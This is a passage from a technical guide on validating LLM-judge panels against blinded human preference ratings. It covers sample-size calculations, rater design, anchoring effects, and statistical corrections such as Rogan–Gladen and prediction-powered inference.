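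Ties increase the number of human judgments needed. The median tie rate on Chatbot Arena was 11%, but it rose to 21% among the close pairs. At a 21% tie rate, getting 783 decisive votes would take about 990 comparisons.

Lee also tested whether an evaluator could save votes by concentrating them where the systems differ most. The method collects a few votes on each type of prompt, then spends the rest on the types with the largest margins. Lee proves that when the difference is spread evenly over many types, no such strategy does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to its frequency. Replaying the Arena votes under both strategies showed no benefit on average. On MT-Bench, the average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%. Concentrating votes also changes what they measure, since the win rate on prompts where the systems differ most isn't the win rate on everything customers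 ask.

Carefully chosen prompts can make differences easier to detect, at a similar cost. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee warns against using margins from a benchmark of carefully chosen prompts to plan a study of ordinary requests, where margins are likely to be smaller.

Lee's advice on pilots is less convincing. Lee recommends estimating the margin from 30 to 100 votes and gives the example of a 56% win rate in 50 votes, which implies a full study of 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the full study might need as few as 66 votes, or there might be no difference to find.

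### Gaps that affect only some requests

Suppose the panel overstates A's win rate by 10 points on complaints, which make up a fifth of all requests, and has no gap on the rest. The overall gap is 2 points. With d = 0.30, detecting it with a random sample would take about 5,900 comparisons. A sample drawn only from complaints would need 234, because the gap there is five times as large and the number needed falls with the square of the gap.

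An evaluator who suspects in advance that the judge has a problem with complaints can also take a random sample of about 1,170 requests, which should contain 234 complaints, and analyse those separately. Checking every type of request takes many human judgments. Dividing 300 comparisons equally among five types gives each type 60, enough to detect a gap of about 20 points.

Calculating the overall gap from such a sample requires weighting each type's gap by that type's share of all requests. The types don't need equal numbers of human verdicts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* shows that a study can be more efficient if it collects more human ratings where the LLM's ratings predict them poorly.

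### More requests or more people per request

So far, each comparison has had one human verdict. Asking three people about each of 100 comparisons produces as many verdicts as asking one person about each of 300, but the verdicts contain less information because people who see the same two answers tend to agree. If the correlation between two verdicts on the same comparison, ρ, is 0.4, the formula for a judge panel's effective number of votes gives 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 167 independent verdicts. For the directional gap, ρ is the correlation between the judge–human differences on the same comparison. It can be higher than the correlation between the human verdicts because all the differences include the same judge verdict.

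Correlations of this size are realistic. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), three people judged each pair of interfaces, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that behaves roughly like ρ, was 0.525. At that level, three verdicts on one pair carry about as much information as one and a half independent verdicts. A fixed number of verdicts therefore estimates a win rate or a directional gap most precisely when each comparison gets only one verdict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by resampling existing ratings. Rankings were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two.

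In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology (2025) argued for many more raters per item, but mainly for a different purpose. They used five sets of real human labels to simulate two AI models, one that answered with the same probabilities as people and one with added noise. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, then looked for the smallest total that produced a significant difference between the models. The table shows the results for two measures, one based on each item's most common label and the other on the full distribution of labels.

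| Human labels | Most common label: total ratings | Raters per item | Full distribution: total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

On four of the five sets, one or two raters per item were best for the most common label, but the full distribution always required many more. In Google's own summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise adding items to match the majority and adding raters, often more than ten per item, to capture the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, found that even 100 ratings per item could make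 results more reproducible on a fixed budget.

These recommendations have limited relevance to a directional gap, which is an average over requests and doesn't depend on how divided people are about any one of them. The designs in the last two columns also contain fewer than ten items each, and one has only a single item, so they could not represent the variety of requests that an assistant receives. The simulated models gave as many answers per item as the people did, whereas an LLM judge usually gives one verdict. Pandita and colleagues say they have not validated the results with new data. Their advice is more useful to a team that wants to know which requests divide its customers.

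The number of different people matters too, because someone with a strong preference for short answers will apply it to every comparison they judge. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), took this into account. People had labelled the toxic comments in batches of 20, and when the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed for the measure based on the most common label rose from 500 to 2,500.

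Even a small correlation between verdicts from the same person can greatly reduce the number of independent verdicts if a few people make all the judgments. Suppose three people each judge 100 different comparisons, and personal taste gives any two verdicts from the same person a correlation of 0.02. Each person's 100 verdicts then count as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.02), or about 34, so the study has about 100 independent verdicts instead of 300. The total could never exceed 150, however many comparisons each person judged. With the same correlation, thirty people judging 10 comparisons each would provide about 254.

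### Testing many features

An evaluator who finds a gap may test whether length, bold text, tone and other features explain it. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, the level for each falls to 0.5%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors.

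This stricter threshold requires about 70% more comparisons. Detecting a 10-point gap with d = 0.30 would take 397 comparisons instead of 234. The same correction applies when testing many types of request. Naming one or two suspected features in advance, and treating any others as hypotheses to test on new data, requires fewer comparisons.

### What a null result permits

A result that isn't significant can still be consistent with a large gap, as in the earlier sample of 40 comparisons. Lee makes the same point about human preference studies, where an inconclusive result often means the study was too small to detect the difference.

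A larger study can support a stronger conclusion. If 940 comparisons produce 145 disagreements in favour of A and 137 in favour of B, the interval for the gap runs from about −2.6 to +4.4 points. A gap of 5 points or more is then unlikely, although the result doesn't prove that the gap is zero.

Equivalence testing formalizes this. Before collecting any verdicts, the evaluator sets a margin, m, within which a gap would be too small to matter. One test checks whether the gap is below +m and another whether it is above −m. If both are significant at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the gap lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. The 940 comparisons pass with a margin of 5 points, since their 90% interval runs from −2.1 to +3.8. The 40 comparisons would fail even with a margin of 20.

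If the true gap is zero, 80% power requires about 8.56 × d / m² comparisons. With d = 0.30, this gives:

| Margin | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | 257 |
| ±5 points | 1,028 |
| ±3 points | 2,855 |

Showing that the gap is below 5 points takes about 2,060 comparisons if the true gap is 2 points, twice as many as if it is zero.

The margin should depend on the decision. If the panel gives A a 60% win rate, only a gap of at least 10 points could mean that people don't prefer A, so the margin should be at most 10 points. The panel's 60% has its own margin of error, which may call for a smaller limit. With a panel win rate of 53%, the limit falls to 3 points. If the evaluator only wants to rule out that the panel overstates A's win rate by 10 points or more, one of the two tests is enough and requires 186 comparisons. The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, because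 some margin will always be wide enough to contain the interval.

A statistically significant gap can also pass this test. In the earlier example with 30,000 comparisons, the 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.8 points, well within a margin of 2 points.

The interval formula fails when the panel and people never disagree in the sample. Both d and Δ are zero, so the standard error is zero and the gap appears to be known exactly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* acknowledges this problem in its software, which treats 100% agreement in a sample as perfect agreement. The rule of three gives a more realistic limit. If the true disagreement rate is r, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n comparisons is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on r of about 3/n.

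With no disagreements in 100 comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is the limit given for the Amazon catalogue labels. The directional gap can't be larger than the disagreement rate, so it too could be as large as 3 points. One disagreement in the 100 would raise the limit to 4.7%. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 comparisons with no disagreements.

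## Running the human evaluation blind

In the example with systems A and B, the panel chose A on 58% of the comparisons and people chose it on 48%. A sample of 300 comparisons can measure this 10-point gap only if the verdicts are the raters' own and the sample resembles the comparisons the panel judged. The table shows how four common mistakes would change the result.

| Mistake | Assumption | Measured human win rate for A | Measured gap |
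|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.0% | +10.0 points |
| A always appears on the left | Raters pick the left answer out of habit on 10% of comparisons | 53.2% | +4.8 |
| Some raters ask a chatbot | 30% of verdicts come from chatbots that favour A as often as the panel does | 51.0% | +7.0 |
| Raters see the panel's verdict first | 36% of the disagreements disappear | 51.6% | +6.4 |
| The organiser leaves out long answers | A's answers are then 30 words longer than B's, instead of 80 | 45.5% | +5.0 |

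In the last row, the panel's win rate on the sample also falls, to 50.5%. All four mistakes make the panel look closer to people than it is. A mistake can also exaggerate the gap. If B always appeared on the left, the same habit would widen the gap to 14.8 points.

### Fix the question, the raters and the analysis first

Before anyone judges an answer, the evaluator should write down the question for the raters, who the raters will be, how many comparisons they will judge, and how the analysis will treat ties, skipped items and careless raters. Otherwise the evaluator can try several measures or exclusions and report the one that makes the panel of LLM judges look best. The panel's models, prompt and voting rule also have to stay fixed. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, froze its judge before checking it against blinded human ratings.

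Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, did not fully separate choosing a judge from checking it. They had language models write the user's next message in a conversation, and an LLM judge decided whether each message was a genuine follow-up. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 mini on 90.5% of the messages and with the smaller GPT-5.4 nano on 73%. The researchers switched to mini partly because of these results, and also reported the 90.5% as evidence that mini was reliable.

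The judge that agrees most with people in one sample will usually agree with them a little less on new data. If three judges each agree with people 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores in a sample of 100 will average about 88%. An evaluator can use one part of the human sample to choose a judge and the rest to report how well that judge agrees with people.

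### Draw the comparisons at random

The evaluator numbers all 2,000 comparisons that the panel judged and picks 300 with a random number generator. If a rater skips one, another rater should judge it, because replacing it with an easier comparison would change the sample.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, used LLM judges to compare answers to programming tasks from the point of view of particular users, such as a beginner. To check the LLM judges, they asked six graduate students to evaluate 12 comparisons each, from a set of 32. Because the task was demanding, the researchers included only comparisons that were short enough and on which at least two LLM judges agreed. On the 24 comparisons that used the original task wording, the students and the LLM judges agreed 89% of the time.

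That figure probably overstates agreement on the full set, because judges tend to agree with one another on easy comparisons. One of the two pairs of systems in the check had two judges, so for that pair the filter removed every comparison on which they differed. Across the whole study, the judges agreed with one another only 78% of the time. The remaining eight comparisons used prompts rewritten for a particular user. People agreed with the judges less often on these, and Itzhak and colleagues call that part inconclusive.

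The opposite selection, in which people review mainly the cases that judges find uncertain, also causes problems because it misses mistakes that the judges make confidently. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), which used an LLM judge to label job advertisements, recommends that people concentrate on the advertisements that the model flags as borderline or inconsistent, which is a sensible way to correct individual labels. In the customer-support example where customers liked both versions equally, the panel's majority went against the customers on 200 of 1,000 requests. The three judges were unanimous on 110 of those 200, so someone who reviewed only the requests that divided the judges would never see those 110.

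An evaluator can include extra difficult cases as long as the analysis accounts for them. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave reviewers some packets of 100 messages in natural proportions and others with many hard cases. Mini agreed with the reviewers on 94% of the first kind and 87% of the second. The pooled figure of 90.5% gives hard cases more weight than they have in the data, so 94% is the better estimate of mini's usual performance. The hard packets also favoured mini in the comparison between judges, because they included messages on which nano and the full GPT-5.4 disagreed. One of those two had to be wrong on each of these messages, while mini could be right on all of them.

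*BizSage* (2026), which tests AI systems for business research, drew its 100 outputs from all seven systems and three task types to cover the full range of quality. A sample like this gives every system enough ratings, but an overall average should weight each group by its share of the original pool. Deliberately including a wide range of quality also tends to raise the correlation between judge and human scores.

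### Prepare the two answers

Raters shouldn't see system names, version numbers or sign-offs that identify the maker. Someone who knows which version is new may favour it, or may look harder for its faults. LLM judges can also react to names, as Popov found in an experiment with filenames, so the LLM judges and the human raters should read the same text, with these identifiers removed.

Formatting that customers will see, such as bold headings and lists, is part of the answer and should stay. If system A's answers show stray formatting symbols only because the rating page displays them badly, the evaluator should fix the page. To check the blinding, the evaluator can ask raters afterwards to guess which answers came from the new version. With 100 guesses, chance would usually produce between 40 and 60 correct. A higher score may mean that something gave the system away, or that raters assumed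 the better answer came from the newer version.

The software should randomly choose which answer goes on the left and record the choice. For the first mistake in the table, random placement would give a human win rate of 48.2% instead of 53.2%. The record also lets the evaluator check whether raters favoured one side.

People and judges should follow the same instructions. The judge prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) is much like the one Zheng and colleagues used, and both people and judges could use it with little change. But it includes an instruction to disregard length. If the company wants to know what its customers like, that instruction would hide a preference the company needs to measure. The company should first decide what counts as better and then write that into both sets of instructions.

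Differences in instructions can be mistaken for differences in preferences. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), where AI systems build financial models, an LLM judge's scores correlated with expert grades at only 0.204 when its prompt was written by someone without financial expertise, and at 0.627 when it used a structured rubric.

Raters also need the option of recording a tie. Suppose a rater finds two answers equally good and the panel has picked one. A tie differs from the panel's choice by half a point, which gives a squared difference of 0.25. A forced guess differs by a whole point half the time, so its squared difference averages 0.5. The average squared difference determines the margin of error, so forced guesses widen it without adding any information.

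### Hide the judges' scores and reasons

In many human checks, people see the judge's verdict and say whether it is right. Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMAD*, did this in a test of small models that inspect photographs of manufactured objects for defects. GPT-5 scored the models' written answers from 1 to 5. Five experts then reviewed 370 randomly chosen questions. For each, they saw a reference answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's score and explanation, and marked whether they agreed with the score. They agreed 93.8% of the time.

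An expert who would have given an answer 3 points may accept a 4 that comes with a plausible explanation. The 93.8% therefore measures how often experts found the score acceptable, which is an easier test than whether they would have given the same score themselves. The experts explained their objections but didn't give their own scores, so the agreement rate can't show whether GPT-5 was too generous or too strict.

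Arunan and colleagues considered blind scoring but rejected it because giving each answer five related scores would have tired the experts, and a smaller sample might have been too small to be useful. Asking for one blind overall score would have avoided much of that work. To reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, they chose experts who had not helped prepare the questions and reference answers. This prevented the experts from defending their own work, but they could still see GPT-5's score.

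*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared labeling from scratch with editing GPT-4o's labels. People and GPT-4o judged on a three-level scale whether a cited document supported a statement, using 45 submissions on 36 topics. People gave the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and in 72% when they edited its label. Disagreement fell from 44% to 28%, the 36% reduction used in the table. Some of the added agreement may have been an improvement, since seeing GPT-4o's label could have led people to a passage they had missed.

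In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured the harm directly by making the AI wrong on purpose. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and half judged it afterwards.

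| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged before seeing the AI | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when giving their own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The second row shows that judging first didn't protect people once they saw the wrong assessment. The difference between the two groups in that row was not statistically significant.

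Only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7%) ended up with the AI's assessment. Another 58 gave the correct one, and the other 67 chose "medium". Many of those 67 may have noticed the conflict and compromised. Similarly, a rater comparing two AI answers might prefer B, see that the panel chose A and record a tie. The tie would halve the measured disagreement even though the rater hadn't accepted the panel's verdict.

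A second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100 confirmed the main effect. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged first rated the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 for those who had seen the AI's assessment. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Judging a defendant differs from comparing two chatbot answers, and the participants were not professionals. But the cases were deliberately easy, so a shift of about 10 points is reason for concern about closer decisions.

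Dietz's essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls uncritical approval of LLM labels the Rubber-Stamp Effect. Dietz overstates the results of Agudo and colleagues by citing them as having found that showing the system's assessment first usually leads to blind agreement. Most of their participants rejected the wrong assessment. Dietz is more convincing in warning that if developers feed a judge corrections from people who saw its labels, they train it on verdicts it has already influenced.

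Reviewers don't reliably catch the worst errors either. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people who monitored an algorithm's estimates changed 64% of those with smaller errors and only 60% of those with the largest. A low correction rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes the same point about clinicians who make few changes to AI drafts.

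Raters should give their verdicts before they see anything from the judges, and the analysis should use those first verdicts even if raters later change their minds. Shekkizhar and colleagues followed the first part of this rule. Their reviewers saw the conversation and the judge's criteria, but not the model's identity, the source of the data, or the judge's label and reasons.

Dietz objects that blind grading leaves people without support. Long answers and complicated criteria are hard to reduce to one score, and people often revise their criteria as they grade. Choosing between two answers is usually easier than scoring each one, and a practice round on comparisons outside the sample lets raters settle their criteria. Dietz prefers to have experts list the facts that a good answer should contain and let a language model look for them. That suits requests for information, but a list of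 facts doesn't capture whether a condolence letter has the right tone.

### Keep track of who rated what

Each verdict should carry a code for the person who gave it. Without one, the evaluator can't tell whether a large gap comes from customers in general or from one rater who dislikes long answers, and can't calculate a margin of error that accounts for individual raters' habits. A second person should also judge some of the comparisons. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not calculate agreement between their reviewers, so readers can't tell how many of the disagreements with mini came from differences between reviewers.

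Raters who paste the answers into a chatbot turn the human sample into another LLM judge. The evaluator should forbid this in the instructions, record how long each verdict takes and ask afterwards whether anyone used AI, with a promise that honest answers won't affect payment. The evaluator can also include test items. For example, if a perturbation test has shown that LLM judges favor answers with fake citations, a rater who repeatedly favors such answers may be using an LLM, or may just be careless.

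These test items should come from outside the main sample. Removing raters because they often agree with the panel on the real comparisons would change the result the study is meant to measure. The evaluator should therefore base exclusion rules on the test items or the timing, and set them in advance.

### Choose raters who fit the question

Customers are the best raters when the question is which version customers prefer. Crowd workers, people recruited online for small paid tasks, may be an acceptable substitute if judging the answers takes no special knowledge and the workers resemble the customers in age, language and reasons for asking. But they can't replace people with relevant experience, such as the local clinicians in the Rwandan study.

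Judging correctness in a specialist field requires experts. *BizSage* used five raters with doctoral-level training in economics or business, none of whom had helped to develop the system. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and an LLM's grades differed substantially from those of a committee of experienced members and judges.

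The raters' expertise has to match the task. The five experts who checked GPT-5's scores in *RobustMAD* were mainly machine-learning researchers, but the scored answers were about defects in objects such as cables and circuit boards. The reference answers gave the experts some of the knowledge they lacked, but their judgments then depended on those answers being right.

Experts don't necessarily agree with one another. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated language models' analyses of financial reports on qualities such as relevance and clarity. Their agreement was close to chance, and sometimes below it. In *FrontierFinance*, graders used a detailed rubric, and their scores had a correlation of 0.986 with one another. The tasks were also different, so the rubric may explain only part of the contrast. When experts agree as little as they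 did in the first study, the average of five ratings depends heavily on which experts gave them, and the evaluation needs clearer criteria or more experts.

### When a reference answer is worth more than a preference

An expert can spend an hour choosing between pairs of answers or writing a reference answer that the judge receives with the question. A reference answer can help the judge mark any number of answers to the same question, including those from future versions of the assistant, while a preference applies only to the two answers compared.

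References help most when a question has a correct answer that the judge might not know. A reference solution also helped GPT-4 mark mathematics in the study by Zheng and colleagues. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges on questions about business and finance, such as how three methods of reporting ownership in another company differ, and had people label the models' answers for correctness. Without a reference, the judges agreed closely with experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. References written by experts removed most of this problem.

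The source of the reference answers matters. In *RobustMAD*, GPT-5 drafted the questions and answers, 12 experts reviewed them all, and GPT-5 then served as the judge. The review took about 560 hours for 11,890 questions, or less than three minutes each. The reviewers saw GPT-5's draft before forming their own view, so anchoring could have affected them too. Any error they missed stayed in the reference that GPT-5 used to judge other systems. Having an expert write the reference without seeing a draft avoids this, but it takes more expert time.

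References are less useful when many different answers could be equally good. A judge that compares a condolence letter with a single example may mark down a better letter for being different. For tasks like this, the expert's hour is better spent on blind preferences. The company might use both for its assistant, with references for questions about refund rules and preferences for how it handles complaints. It would still need a sample of human judgments to check the judge's verdicts, because a judge with the right reference can still favor longer answers.

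### People are biased too

Human raters may have the same weaknesses as the judges. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers that sounded more assertive. Chatbot Arena voters in the study by Maia Polo and colleagues also seemed to value length more than the LLM judges did. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human labels may no longer be a reliable ground truth in some settings, and notes that judges trained on human ratings inherit the biases in them.

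An LLM judge is sometimes right when it disagrees with a person. In the TREC study, an independent human judge re-examined disagreements and sided more with GPT-4o than with the first human judge. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which AI models extracted hospital quality measures from records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the people. In *FinTrace* (2026), an LLM judge agreed more closely with the average of two annotators on the quality of final answers (0.720) than the annotators did with each other (0.567). This comparison gives the judge an advantage, as comparisons with a group's combined verdict usually do.

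For questions with a correct answer, the evaluator should have an expert settle the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from a person and which from the panel. The expert should also check a random sample of cases where the two agreed. If the expert reviews only disagreements, the panel can get credit for cases where the person was wrong, but nobody will find the mistakes that both made.

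The objection doesn't hold for preferences, because the human sample supplies the standard for comparison. The directional gap measures how far the panel departs from a stated human standard, such as what this company's customers choose when they see two answers without names.

A gap of zero therefore doesn't make an answer true. Suppose system A confidently tells customers that the refund period is 60 days when the company allows 30. Customers and the panel may both prefer A's answer because it sounds clear and generous. The panel then predicts the customers' choice perfectly, but the company is still giving customers false information. It also needs staff to check each answer against the refund policy, and it should report those results separately from the customers' preferences.

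## Correcting the result and bounding what remains

In the example with systems A and B, the panel preferred A on 58% of the 2,000 comparisons, while people chose A on 48% of a random 300. An evaluator could ignore the panel's verdicts and report the human figure, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 54%. A correction that combines both sets of verdicts is worth using only if it narrows that interval. One of the two main methods narrows it slightly, and the other nearly doubles its width.

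### Working backwards from the panel's error rates

Medical researchers have a similar problem with screening tests, which miss some patients and flag some healthy people. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the true share of people with a disease from the share who test positive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

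The method takes two rates from the human sample. The panel's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of people's choices for A that the panel matched: 120 / 144, or 0.833. Its specificity, q₀, is the same share for B: 102 / 156, or 0.654. Solving the earlier formula for a judge's win rate, p = π · q₁ + (1 − π)(1 − q₀), for the human win rate π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

π = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.58 + 0.654 − 1) / (0.654 + 0.833 − 1) = 0.48

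The same formula turns the 60% from the customer-support example, where the two rates were 0.9 and 0.7, back into the true 50%.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these two rates, using 1,000 answers and 200 human labels. The usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except at the few values where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The corrected intervals again contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

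The width comes from the formula for the variance. If the panel judged N comparisons and people labelled n of them, choosing A on m₁ and B on m₀, the variance of the estimate is

[ p(1 − p) / (N − n) + (1 − π)² · q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + π² · q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In the example, this gives a standard error of 5.7 points and an interval from about 37% to 59%. The interval is wide mainly because the formula has a small denominator. When the human win rate rises by one point, the panel's rises by only 0.487 points, so working backwards roughly doubles any error in the panel's win rate or in the two estimated rates. If the estimated specificity had been one standard error lower, at 0.616, the estimated win rate would have been 44% instead of 48%. If a judge's two rates add up to 1, it favours A equally often whatever people prefer, and the formula gives no estimate because its denominator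 is zero.

Rogan–Gladen also uses the human verdicts only to estimate the panel's error rates. This is an advantage if the labelled comparisons have a different human win rate from the rest, provided that the error rates are the same. Here the labelled comparisons are a random sample, so the method leaves out the most direct evidence available, which is that people chose A on 48% of them.

A judge must therefore be quite accurate before this method beats the human labels alone. The condition Lee and colleagues derive implies that a judge comparing two evenly matched systems, and equally accurate in both directions, must be right more than 85.4% of the time, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

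### Starting from the human verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023, works the other way round. It starts with the human win rate and uses the panel to check whether the labelled sample was typical:

estimate = human win rate on the sample + w × (panel's win rate on the other 1,700 comparisons − panel's win rate on the sample)

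Suppose the random sample happened to favor A, so that the panel preferred A on 62% of the sample but only 57% of the remaining requests. People probably chose A too often on that sample as well, so with a weight w of 0.42, the method would lower the human figure by 0.42 × 5 = 2.1 points. In the actual example, the panel prefers A on 58% of both parts, so the estimate stays at 48% whatever the weight, though the weight still determines the margin of error.

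The original version of PPI uses a weight of 1, which amounts to subtracting the measured directional gap from the panel's win rate: 58% − 10 points. Its variance is

(variance of the panel's verdicts) / (N − n) + (variance of the panel–human differences) / n = 0.244 / 1,700 + 0.250 / 300

The standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the human labels alone. The differences between the panel's verdicts and people's have the same variance as the human verdicts themselves (0.250), so the gap can't be estimated more precisely than the human win rate. The first term adds the panel's own sampling error.

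A smaller weight works better because the panel's verdicts only partly predict the human ones. In the sample, people chose A on 69% of the comparisons that the panel gave to A and on 19% of those it gave to B. If the sample contains too many comparisons that the panel gives to A, each extra point in the panel's win rate should therefore raise the human win rate by about half a point (0.69 − 0.19). This suggests a weight of about 0.5, but the formula above uses 0.42 because chance also affects the panel's win rate on the other 1,700 comparisons.

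On a random sample, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is exactly what the same formula gives with a weight of 1 / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), or 2.05, so one table can cover both methods.

| Method | Weight | Standard error | 95% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.9 points | 42% to 54% | 300 |
| PPI with the best weight | 0.42 | 2.6 points | 43% to 53% | 378 |
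| PPI with full weight | 1 | 3.1 points | 42% to 54% | 256 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.05 | 5.7 points | 37% to 59% | 78 |

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses the judge's win rate on all the comparisons, including the labelled ones. In this version, the best weight is 0.50 and the estimate is the same. Full weight gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so it neither helps nor hurts.

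PPI with the best weight is hard to improve on. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method has a lower variance when verdicts are binary and the method uses only the verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two families of corrections and derives conditions under which PPI has a strictly smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

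The corrected interval of 43% to 53% contains 50%, so the evidence doesn't show that people prefer either system. The panel's own interval, about 56% to 60%, was entirely above 50% and suggested a clear win for A.

The correction applies only to the win rate, so it doesn't make the panel's individual verdicts any safer to use as preference data.

### How many human labels the panel saves

How much a judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.24. Jane Paik Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* uses it to plan a study in advance. Let n* be the number of human labels that a study without a judge would need. With N judge verdicts, the number of human labels needed for the same precision is

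n = n* (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² · n* / N)

This is Kim's variance equation solved for n, assuming every comparison is equally likely to go to a person. As the number of judge verdicts, N, grows, the number of human labels needed falls towards n*(1 − ρ²), but never below it. The table shows how many human labels, used with judge verdicts, match the precision of 200 human labels alone.

| ρ² | 400 judge verdicts | 2,000 judge verdicts | Unlimited judge verdicts |
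|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 189 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.24 | 173 | 156 | 152 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 92 | 65 | 60 |

Kim illustrates the correction with ρ² = 0.70 and 2,000 judge verdicts, where 65 human ratings are as informative as 200 without the judge. The panel in the example has a ρ² of only 0.24, so the evaluator would need 156. More panel verdicts would hardly help. With 2,000 of them, the 300 human labels are as informative as 378 alone, and no number of verdicts could raise that above 396. A very close comparison would still need thousands of human labels. If people choose A 48% of the time, establishing that they prefer B takes about 4,900 human labels without the panel and about 3,700 with unlimited panel verdicts.

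The planning value of ρ² must come from a pilot or an earlier study, and Kim warns that overestimating it leaves the study with too few human ratings. If an evaluator plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the 65 ratings will be equivalent to about 126 ratings instead of 200. Evaluators can guard against this by using a low value or repeating the calculation over a range of values.

Kim uses a doubly robust estimator, a method from research on missing data. It predicts a human rating for every item, then uses the items that people did rate to correct the average prediction. Each correction is weighted by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. The result is valid in large samples if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. An evaluator who draws the sample with a random number generator knows the probabilities,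 so a bad judge can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

Because the sampling probabilities are known, the evaluator can also send more of one kind of item to people. Kim considers 1,000 items in two equal groups, one where the judge predicts human ratings well (ρ² = 0.8) and one where it doesn't (0.3). Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By the formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is modest. In Kim's comparisons, the saving reached 12.9% when the groups differed greatly and was just over 2% when they differed moderately. A bad allocation needs far more ratings for the same precision, such as 195 when 150 come from the first group and 45 from the second.

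### Why the savings rarely reach a factor of two

When combined with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, so halving the number of labels requires a ρ² of 0.5. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when a judge that marks answers right or wrong is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates. This limit applies to a team testing a new model that is better than any available judge.

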